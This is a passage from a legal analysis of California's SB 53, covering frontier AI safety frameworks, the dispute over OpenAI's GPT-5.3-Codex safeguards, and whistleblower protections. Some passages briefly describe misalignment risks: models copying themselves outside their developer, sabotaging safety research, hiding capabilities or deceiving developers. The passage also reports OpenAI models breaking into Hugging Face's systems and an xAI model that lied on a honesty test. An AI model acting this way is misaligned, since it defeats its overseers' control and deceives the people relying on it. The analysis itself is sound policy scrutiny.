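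These restraints depend on someone being able to check the unredacted original. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 requires developers to keep the originals but doesn't expressly let the Attorney General request them, although the state may be able to get them by other means during an investigation. Meanwhile, employees who have seen the full text are best placed to notice a breach of a redacted term.

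### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a developer had departed from its safety framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

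OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model. That report described narrower conditions under which the extra safeguards were necessary.

The accusation is unproven, but it shows why the two kinds of violation need separate treatment. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, OpenAI departed from it, and on the plain reading of SB 53 it does not matter that OpenAI sincerely understood the framework differently. OpenAI would have a much better defense against a charge of misstating its compliance. When a commitment is ambiguous, a developer can more easily show that its interpretation was reasonable, and the good-faith exception then protects what it said. If OpenAI is right about the framework, there was no departure.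 The case therefore depends mainly on what OpenAI's own commitment means.

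## How far a developer controls the promise it must keep

OpenAI wrote the commitment that the Midas Project accuses it of breaking. It could have worded the commitment more loosely, put it in another document, or changed it before releasing the model. Every large frontier developer has these options, and SB 53 limits them only lightly.

### Which document counts as the framework

Anthropic adopted a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it had cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the existing practices SB 53 would formalize, so a reader could easily have assumed that this policy would become the binding one. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic explains that it wants the policy to stay focused on its most central measures against catastrophe,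 so it handles legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" the policy in separate documents.

OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Neither the announcement nor the new framework identifies which document served as OpenAI's SB 53 framework between 1 January and 28 May, which matters for the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

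It is less clear which documents serve as the SB 53 frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI. The natural candidates are Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. All three are among the twelve published policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But the same list includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and both companies now name other documents as their SB 53 frameworks.

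The split matters if the binding document contains weaker promises than the voluntary one. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project thinks this happened at Anthropic. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. Anthropic describes the framework as an evolution of practices it has followed for years, and says the document explains its approach to mitigations. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can explain its approach to mitigation without committing to any particular measure, and SB 53 requires only the explanation.

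Gallagher also claims, without giving direct evidence of intent, that Anthropic designed the compliance framework to be easy to pass. The need to cover the law's ten subjects is a good enough reason to write a second document, but it doesn't explain why that document would be thinner.

### Promises in other documents

Suppose Meridian, the invented developer that skipped an outside test for biological weapons, had promised the test in a voluntary "Release Policy" and written in its SB 53 framework only that it "may consult outside experts". If it then released a model without the test, it would break a public promise but would not violate its duty to comply with its framework.

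The ban on misstatements still covers what Meridian says about its Release Policy, even though the policy is voluntary. If Meridian claims in a system card that it followed the policy when it didn't, it has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the ban prohibits unless Meridian made the statement honestly and reasonably. The same applies to a sentence on its website like "We test every model before release", which becomes false once Meridian drops the practice.

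A promise such as "We will test every model" is a harder case. If the managers meant it when they published it, it accurately stated their intentions, and changing their minds later does not obviously make it a misstatement. So a company has probably not violated SB 53 if it breaks its voluntary policy and openly admits doing so.

The Attorney General could reply that a document's label should not determine whether it counts as a framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both seem to fit that definition. OpenAI's own text supports this argument, since OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment.

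However, the statute requires a developer to publish "a" framework, in the singular, and both companies have publicly identified theirs. If every safety policy became binding, companies would also have a reason to publish less. A court would probably accept the developer's choice of document. The most likely exception is a framework that relies on another document for something SB 53 requires the framework to cover.

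### Which version binds after a change

Section 22757.12(b) lets a developer change its framework at any time. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not forbid changes that weaken the framework, and it sets no standard for the justification. It does not specify which version binds the developer until the new one is published.

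Suppose Meridian's managers delete the promise of an outside test on 1 April, release the untested model on 2 April, and publish the revised framework on 30 April. The law can be read in two ways.

- **The new version binds from 1 April.** The 30 days run from the change, which implies that a framework can change before the public sees the new text. On this reading Meridian has complied.
- **The old version binds until 30 April.** The developer must comply with a framework and also publish it conspicuously, and a public promise is worth little if a company can cancel it in secret. On this reading the release was a departure.

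The first reading fits the law's words better, but the second fits its purpose of transparency, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally. If a court adopted the first reading, Meridian would still have to prove that it made the change on 1 April and did not invent it after the release, so an undated decision or a remark in a meeting should not be enough.

A company's own rules for changing its framework can help settle when a change takes effect. At OpenAI, named officials and executives may propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department oversees the process, and material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI promises to publish updates, with justifications, "within 30 days of the update", but does not say whether they take effect before publication. This procedure is part of the framework, so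 if an executive skipped it to approve a release, that would arguably itself be a departure from the framework.

If Meridian writes in its system card on 2 April that it "complied with its framework", the statement may be literally true under the first reading, but the only framework a reader can consult still contains the promise of a test. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance as well as false ones, and this one looks misleading. Meridian could avoid the problem by disclosing the change at once, which the law is meant to encourage.

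Under either reading, a developer cannot undo a past departure by amending its framework later. If Meridian releases the model on 2 April and deletes the promise on 3 April, it has still departed from the framework in force on the day of release.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions made "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would put a certain safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. According to Gallagher, version 3.0 dropped the central commitment to pause development when Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds.

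Gallagher quotes two Anthropic insiders on the reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky said he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

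Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" in its announcement of the new version. If that is right, section 22757.12(b) did not apply, so SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change or publish it within 30 days, though Anthropic did publish it.

The result would have been similar if the policy had been Anthropic's SB 53 framework. Anthropic could still have removed the pause, but it would have had to publish a justification and comply with the old text for any release before the change. SB 53 guards against a company quietly abandoning a commitment, which Anthropic had warned about, but the company can still do so publicly.

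OpenAI's main change was to introduce the Frontier Governance Framework. If the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework until May, then OpenAI replaced the whole document, which would clearly be a material change. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to justify the replacement. OpenAI said in its announcement that the new document applies relevant parts of its approach to specific legal obligations, and that explanation may have been enough. If another document was the framework before May, the question of what OpenAI had to justify would be different.

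The timing also affects how SB 53 applies to OpenAI's conduct in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Changes OpenAI makes to its framework after the attack can bind it only in the future. Its conduct during the attack must be compared with the framework it had in July, which by then was the Frontier Governance Framework.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that, under the framework, OpenAI will not release a High model before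 putting safeguards in place.

The rating was a precaution. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. It used three kinds of test:

- hacking puzzles at a professional level, on which the model matched its predecessor;
- attacks on web applications with known types of flaw, on which it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for its predecessor;
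- complete attacks on simulated networks, in which it solved 80% of the scenarios, against about 53%.

No earlier OpenAI model had passed the thresholds on all three. In response, OpenAI guarded against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, restricting suspicious accounts and creating an identity-checked program for security professionals.

The safeguards that the Midas Project said were missing guard against misalignment, the danger that the model itself works against its developer. A model that is good at hacking might use that skill to copy itself outside the company or sabotage research, with no malicious user involved. Under the Midas Project's interpretation, a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require these safeguards.

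OpenAI had addressed the point in the system card before the accusation became news. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's ambiguous wording could suggest that the safeguards were necessary for any internal deployment of a High model, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". It said it had intended to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

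*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this on proxy evaluations and the judgment of its own experts.

The critics did not accept the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the law's co-sponsor, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted it had not followed its plan. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the passage was clear. According to Gallagher, so did Steven Adler, who investigated the matter separately. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

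The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. There appears to have been no public finding on the allegation since. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July, after the Hugging Face attack, that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

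### Testing the two readings

If a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require the safeguard, OpenAI has little left to argue, because its own system card describes the shortfall. OpenAI monitored internal use of its coding models only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The results somewhat reassured the company because they suggested that the model had little tendency toward misalignment, but a low risk does not excuse a developer from a safeguard it promised unconditionally.

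On this reading, the departure may also have begun before the public release. The safeguard Fortune describes concerns large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI was already using the model widely inside the company and should have rated it High by then, the safeguards were due at that point. SB 53 could apply to the period from 1 January.

On OpenAI's reading, the result depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI observed "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency" in the simulated attacks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security company. It also failed the simulated attacks that most required it to evade defenses.

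OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Mowshowitz reports that the model scored 77.3% on a later version of that test, up from 64% for its predecessor. It is hard to say how much of this large improvement reflects autonomy rather than better coding.

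Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI fails even on its own reading. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level. It could not rule out High autonomy either, so under the same rule it would have to apply the safeguards. The argument is strong evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence of noncompliance, because caution about one capability does not commit a company to caution about every other unless its framework contains a general rule requiring it.

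| What the framework required | Were the safeguards due? | Was there a departure? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards whenever cyber capability is High | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Safeguards when cyber capability is High and the model has long-range autonomy | Only if the model had that autonomy | Probably not, on OpenAI's assessment |
| The same, but the developer must assume any autonomy it cannot rule out | Probably | Probably |

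### Whose reading a court would adopt

No court has yet interpreted a safety framework under SB 53, so any prediction of how one would is uncertain. A framework is unusual because a private company writes it, as it would a contract, but breaking it violates a statute.

OpenAI's private intention probably would not determine what its framework means. A company publishes a framework to tell outsiders what it will do, and outsiders can only read the words. Courts also tend to interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favor the Midas Project if a court applied that rule to a framework. OpenAI's promise to make its meaning "more explicit" later suggests that the February text did not express it well.

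OpenAI could reasonably reply that courts are often reluctant to penalize someone under an unclear rule, because people should have fair warning of what is illegal. That argument is weaker than usual here, since OpenAI chose the words itself. A better argument is that its reading fits the danger the safeguard addresses. OpenAI explains in the system card that hacking skill removes one obstacle to a model's escape or sabotage, but that a model would also need autonomy to succeed. A safeguard against that combination does not have to apply to a model that has only one of the two.

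But a careful drafter might well have tied the safeguard to hacking ability alone, because OpenAI had tests for hacking and no good test for autonomy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the version that introduced the current categories, explains that OpenAI had demoted long-range autonomy to a "research category" because it considered the area not mature enough. A safeguard that depended on a capability with no threshold might never take effect, however dangerous the model became.

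The Midas Project's reading seems somewhat more likely to win. Several people who examined the text found it clear, and OpenAI conceded that the wording could give that impression. The system card's note does not change this, because it appeared with the release and announced no amendment to the framework. The note would mainly help OpenAI show good faith if it were accused of a misstatement.

OpenAI might also argue that the Preparedness Framework was never its SB 53 framework, so breaking it could not violate the duty to comply. It did not make this argument in the replies Nolan reported. The argument would be risky because, unless OpenAI had published another framework by February, it would be admitting that it had none then, even though the law had required one since 1 January.

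The same dispute would be harder to bring today. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the second tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as High, but OpenAI attaches no misalignment safeguard to it. Beyond its general commitment on unacceptable risk, OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model. The experts who raised the issue again in July asked about a specific safeguard that OpenAI no longer promises in its named framework.

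### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

Mowshowitz thinks it is right that SB 53 holds OpenAI accountable in this dispute, but notes that the law also punishes the company for making good commitments and admitting that it had not met them. A competitor with weaker commitments would not have broken them. If lawyers at other companies notice this, they will advise against specific promises.

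A specific promise can make a departure easy to detect. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework promising not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could compare the two numbers, and under SB 53 the comparison would have been strong evidence of a departure.

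Google's promise is harder to check. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google evaluates a model again after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had carried out further safety evaluations before launch. More than doubling a score looks like a material increase, but Google could argue that one reasoning test is weak evidence of dangerous capabilities. If it did carry out those further evaluations, it may have kept its promise even if the increase was material.

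Much of the language in OpenAI's new framework is flexible. For instance, it says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which OpenAI can hardly violate. OpenAI also promises to draft and implement a remediation plan if it finds that it has failed to follow the European Union's code of practice, but it makes no matching promise about SB 53. Some commitments are firm enough to enforce. OpenAI says that covered models undergo evaluations before deployment, and that it documents a justification for accepting the remaining risk. These are descriptions in the present tense, but SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach, so the duty to comply with the framework would mean very little if descriptions were not binding.

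Supporters of the law have several replies. A framework must address ten subjects, although a developer can say little about each. A developer that weakens its framework must publish a justification, which journalists and competitors will read. OpenAI also uses its framework to meet European rules, which gives it another reason to include detail. If the fines are too small to influence a release, as Mowshowitz believes, they are probably also too small to make a company rewrite its safety policy.

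The best reply is that voluntary promises weaken too. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from a document that it did not consider legally binding, and its staff cited competitors in explaining why. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. A modest promise that the state can enforce may therefore be worth more than an ambitious one that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that it was "especially embarrassing" to violate a law that lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

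Showing whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer would require a systematic comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, just before the law took effect, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scoring the 2026 documents on the same criteria would help, though a fair comparison would have to separate the binding frameworks from the voluntary policies beside them. For now, the evidence is mostly the choices of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both put a separate document under the law and kept their more ambitious one outside it. Those choices are consistent with the vagueness argument, but they are weak evidence for it because they come from only two companies and have several possible motives.

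Gallagher proposes taking the drafting away from developers. She compares AI frameworks to financial accounts, which American companies prepare under standards written by an independent board that a federal regulator oversees. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom she cites as an opponent of this approach, considers the lack of prescribed standards a strength of SB 53 because the technology changes so fast. A middle position is possible because California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be, as the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues notes. Requiring more detail would leave each developer free to choose its own safeguards but make it much easier to tell whether the developer had used them.

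## Which employees may report a departure

Outsiders can compare a framework with a system card, but often only someone inside the company knows whether a promised test took place. Two California statutes may protect that person. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protects "covered employees", the staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5, an older and more general statute, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. Critics often treat section 1107.1 as the only protection, and so greatly understate how many employees can report a departure.

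### Who counts as a covered employee

Section 1107(b), as published on FindLaw, defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition depends on a person's responsibilities, not job title. Because it concerns the risk of an incident, an employee can qualify at a company that has never had one.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, and the Labor Code's definition is the one that helps determine who is covered. In the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), both definitions list the same four kinds of incident, but the Labor Code version is wider in two ways:

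- It refers to foundation models, which do not have to pass the computing threshold for a frontier model. The employer must still be a frontier developer, but someone who works only on its smaller models can be a covered employee.
- It includes theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in damage to or loss of property. The main Act requires death or bodily injury.

If thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to empty bank accounts, that is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but it is one under the main Act only if it also meets the test for a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the theft alone would qualify under the Labor Code. The weights are valuable, and the main Act defines property to include intangible property. But the Labor Code chapter does not incorporate that definition, and the developer still has the original weights after a thief copies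 them.

The wider definition covers people who protect model weights as well as people who study dangerous behavior. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a developer's staff, because anyone who works on information security helps address the risk of unauthorized access. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but that a court may have to decide.

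The narrowest reading fits the text badly because weight theft is one of the four listed incidents, and a team that studies catastrophic risk may have no role in preventing such theft. "Addressing" is also a broad word, and SB 53 requires courts to construe the whole act liberally.

The problem with the broadest reading is that it leaves out too few people. The Legislature replaced "employee" with "covered employee" late in the bill's history, so the new term must exclude a good number of employees. Everyone with a password helps keep the weights safe, but "responsible for" suggests a job duty.

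A court will probably look at what the employee does. An engineer who controls access to the weights seems to be covered, but one who protects the payroll system does not. A researcher who builds tools to catch models deceiving their developer should be covered, because such deception is one of the four incidents. An engineer who makes models better at mathematics probably isn't covered, unless her job also includes safety work.

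Employees who qualify can report matters outside their own field. Section 1107.1 limits what they can report, but it does not require the subject to match their duties. For example, an engineer who secures the model weights can report that the company skipped a test for biological weapons risk.

SB 53 does not specify when a person must hold the relevant responsibility. Suppose Meridian, the invented developer from earlier, moves a safety evaluator to its advertising team in May, and she reports in June what she saw in April. Meridian could argue that she was no longer a covered employee when she made the report. Accepting that argument would let companies easily remove protection from someone they distrust by transferring them, so a court construing the law liberally would have good reason to reject it. The transfer might also be retaliation if Meridian made it because of an earlier report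 she had made.

Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, so they are the first to decide who is covered. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' chief lawyers to identify these employees and notify them. An employee left off the list is still protected, because the statute defines who is covered, but she may never learn that she is. A company that does notify her will find it awkward to deny later that she was covered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* tells employers that they must notify all employees. That overstates the statute, but a company that notified everyone would not have to guess who is covered.

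### How the bill lost its wider protections

SB 53 began largely as a whistleblower bill. The March 2025 version did not require a framework. Apart from provisions for planning a public computing cluster, it would mainly have barred developers from silencing or punishing any employee who reported a "critical risk" or false statements about how the developer managed such a risk.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains this approach. Most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information, so whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense". The bill's sponsors, including Encode, told the committee that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious risk, but that company contracts might stop them from reporting it. This reasoning applies to researchers and engineers in general, not only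 those with safety duties.

By July the bill also required developers to publish safety protocols, and every employee still qualified for the whistleblower protections. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer could not use a contract or policy to stop an outside firm that helped it assess or manage catastrophic risk, or that firm's employees, from giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer. The committee's summary of this rule does not mention retaliation, so a developer might still have been free to stop hiring an evaluator that reported it.

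The amendments of 2 and 5 September, which the San Francisco Public Press traced, narrowed the protections. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate gave the bill its final approval on 13 September, eight days after the last amendment. The Assembly committee's analysis for the 11 September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It does not list the equally important change from all employees to covered employees, although it describes the new definition later. It also notes that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

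At that hearing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets, and said they also worried about harm to their public image.

These concerns justify only part of the change. Even the July draft did not protect people who went to journalists, such as a tester who gave a company's secrets to a newspaper. But protecting more people could lead to more retaliation claims, which are often public, and more reports to officials, which could leak.

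The September changes also affected reports of departures less than reports of danger. By then the bill had made it illegal for a developer to break its own framework, so section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported a departure.

### What section 1102.5 protects

Section 1107.1(j)(1), as it appears on FindLaw, provides that SB 53's new protections do not "impair or limit" the older statute, section 1102.5, and that employees outside the covered group keep their right to report under it. They can report violations of the main Act, such as a departure, and violations of the whistleblower chapter itself. For example, a product designer could report that her company had punished a safety evaluator for going to the Attorney General.

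Under section 1102.5, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The belief need not be correct. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told the Attorney General in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards required by the company's framework. Several outside readers found the framework clear on that point, so the engineer's belief would very likely have been reasonable even if a court later accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

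The belief must still concern a violation of law. If Meridian breaks a promise in its voluntary Release Policy, an employee who knows that the policy is separate from the SB 53 framework has no violation to report, unless Meridian also misdescribed what it did. An employee who honestly confuses the two documents has a stronger claim to protection, particularly if Meridian's documents refer to each other. Either way, moving promises into a voluntary policy also reduces what a developer's ordinary employees can safely report.

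Section 1102.5 protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects testimony to a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. An employee could therefore report a departure to the Office of Emergency Services as well as the Attorney General. The section does not mention journalists or watchdog groups, so it would not protect an employee who told only a watchdog group like the Midas Project.

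The protection applies whether or not disclosing the information is part of the employee's job. A compliance officer who tells her manager that a test is missing has made a protected report, even though Meridian employs her to find such problems.

Under section 1102.5, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a legal violation. If a manager at Meridian tells a technical writer to describe an outside test that never happened, the writer can refuse, because publishing the claim would be a misstatement. Section 1107.1 has no similar rule, so covered employees too depend on section 1102.5 for this protection.

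Refusing to take part in an activity may be riskier than reporting it. The rule on refusals omits the words "reasonable cause to believe" and, as worded, covers only an activity that *would* result in a violation, so an employee who refuses because of a reasonable mistake may have no protection. An OpenAI engineer who had refused to help release GPT-5.3-Codex might have been protected only if a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework.

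Section 1102.5 also protects an employee from retaliation when her employer only believes that she has disclosed information or may do so. It covers reports she made in a previous job, which matters in an industry where a few developers hire from each other. It also protects employees whose family members have made reports. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53 for leaving out family members, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. That is a fair criticism of section 1107.1, but section 1102.5 partly addresses it by protecting family members when the report concerns a violation of law.

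It is less clear that the law protects reports about a *planned* departure. Meridian's managers decided in March to release a model in April without the promised test. An employee's complaint in March does not obviously disclose "a violation", since Meridian could still keep its promise. The rule on refusals fits better because it covers activities that would result in a violation. Section 1107.1 does not clearly cover the complaint either. It protects covered employees who report that the developer "has violated" the law or that its activities pose a serious enough danger, and an untested model may or may not be dangerous. A court might well protect the March complaint anyway, since internal reporting is meant to give the company a chance to correct itself.

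### Whether only covered employees can report

The San Francisco Public Press compares SB 53 with other whistleblower laws and says that SB 53 protects only employees "in a narrow safety role". This is accurate for section 1107.1, but it appears to overstate the limits on who can report a violation of SB 53.

Subdivision (j)(1) counters the stricter view directly, because it refers to the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of the main Act. The argument for the stricter view is that section 1107.1 expressly gives covered employees this right, and courts sometimes infer that a statute granting something to one group excludes everyone else. The Institute for Law & AI reads the two sections together as allowing both groups to report. There appears to be no court decision on the question yet, but it is difficult to see what else subdivision (j)(1) could mean.

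Employees of smaller frontier developers can also use section 1102.5. They have no departure to report, but they can report a material misstatement about catastrophic risk. Their protection depends on a violation of a statute, so it applies even though SB 53 provides no penalty for a smaller developer's misstatement.

The claim that only covered employees can report is correct for a danger that breaks no law. Suppose Meridian has kept every promise in its framework, and a researcher who works on model capabilities discovers that the company's tests badly underestimate how much a model could help someone make a nerve agent. If she tells the Attorney General, she is reporting a danger but no violation, so section 1102.5 does not apply, and she is probably not a covered employee.

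She may be able to report the danger as a violation. If Meridian claims in its system card that the model gives little help with chemical weapons, and the managers have seen her results, the claim may be a misstatement. Section 1102.5 would then protect a report about the system card. If Meridian published the card honestly and reasonably before her discovery, the good-faith exception means there was no violation, although repeating the claim afterward would be harder to defend.

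How much an ordinary employee can report therefore depends partly on how much the developer has promised. Ignoring the researcher is a departure if Meridian's framework requires it to investigate any credible sign that its tests are unreliable, but it is legal if the framework provides only that Meridian "may review its methods". Loose wording makes departures rarer and leaves employees outside safety roles with fewer dangers they can safely disclose.

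### What covered status adds

Section 1102.5 already covers reports of violations, so covered employees benefit most from the protection for reports of danger alone. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to find a broken promise or a false statement.

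Developers must also give covered employees clear notice of their rights, and large frontier developers must provide them with an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Institute thinks section 1102.5 would protect any employee who used this channel to report a violation, because the reports go to people with authority to investigate. But SB 53 does not require developers to open the channel to employees who are not covered.

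The remaining difference concerns contracts. Section 1102.5 prohibits an employer from making or enforcing a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports. Section 1107.1 adds the word "contract", and separately prohibits contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report under section 1102.5. An employer could argue that a confidentiality agreement with an employee who is not covered is a contract and not a policy. The argument is weak when everyone signs the same form, because requiring that form looks very much like a policy. It does not arise for covered employees, because section 1107.1 names contracts.

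According to the San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI safety researcher William Saunders told a Senate committee in September 2024 that people would lose all their equity in the company if they did not sign an agreement that effectively barred them from criticizing it. Under SB 53, such an agreement cannot prevent a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but the law does not stop a company from asking its employees not to criticize it in public.

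### Reports that contain trade secrets

Subdivision (g) of Section 1102.5 exempts policies that protect the confidentiality of trade secret information, and employers' actions against employees who violate that confidentiality. Read literally, this exception would allow an AI developer to dismiss an employee who revealed a trade secret while reporting a crime.

Much of the evidence of a departure is confidential. In the earlier example, Meridian redacted its promised test limit of 50 and then released a model that scored 62. An employee who reports both numbers to the Attorney General may be disclosing two trade secrets, so the exception gives Meridian a good argument against her.

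An employee can avoid some of this risk by disclosing less. She could report that the score exceeded the limit without giving either number, or that an outside test never took place, which Meridian would struggle to claim as a trade secret. But a less detailed report is harder for the state to check, and an employee should not have to decide alone which details a court would consider secret.

Section 1107.1 contains no trade secret exception. The omission looks deliberate, because SB 53 mentions trade secrets in several other places. If the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services passes a covered employee's report to another part of government, they must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets. The Attorney General must also leave trade secrets out of the annual summary of such reports. These rules suggest that the Legislature expected covered employees to include confidential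 information in their reports and chose to control what happened to it afterward. The lack of an exception may therefore be a significant benefit of covered status, even for an employee who reports a simple departure.

A federal statute, section 1833(b) of Title 18 (in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 18*), also protects some disclosures of trade secrets. An individual is immune from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the employee gives Meridian's two numbers to the Attorney General on those terms, Meridian cannot successfully sue her for trade secret theft.

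Even if immunity prevents Meridian from suing the employee, the company could argue that subdivision (g) lets it fire her. The best reply is that the exception applies only to employees who "violate" the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a disclosure that federal law specifically permits is not a violation. This reading would give both statutes a sensible role, since employers could still punish people who leak secrets to competitors or the press. But neither statute settles the question, and an employee who is not covered takes a real risk by sending detailed evidence.

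When covered employees report a danger that breaks no law, section 1107.1 protects their jobs, but the federal immunity does not apply because it covers only reports of suspected legal violations. If the report contains trade secrets, the developer could try to sue under trade secret law. The employee could answer that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, which section 1107.1 prohibits. That defense seems strong, but less secure than immunity.

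### Contractors and outside evaluators

Both Labor Code sections protect employees, which leaves the many contractors who test AI models in a weak position. The Institute notes that developers often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

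A contractor's actual working arrangements matter more than the word "contractor":

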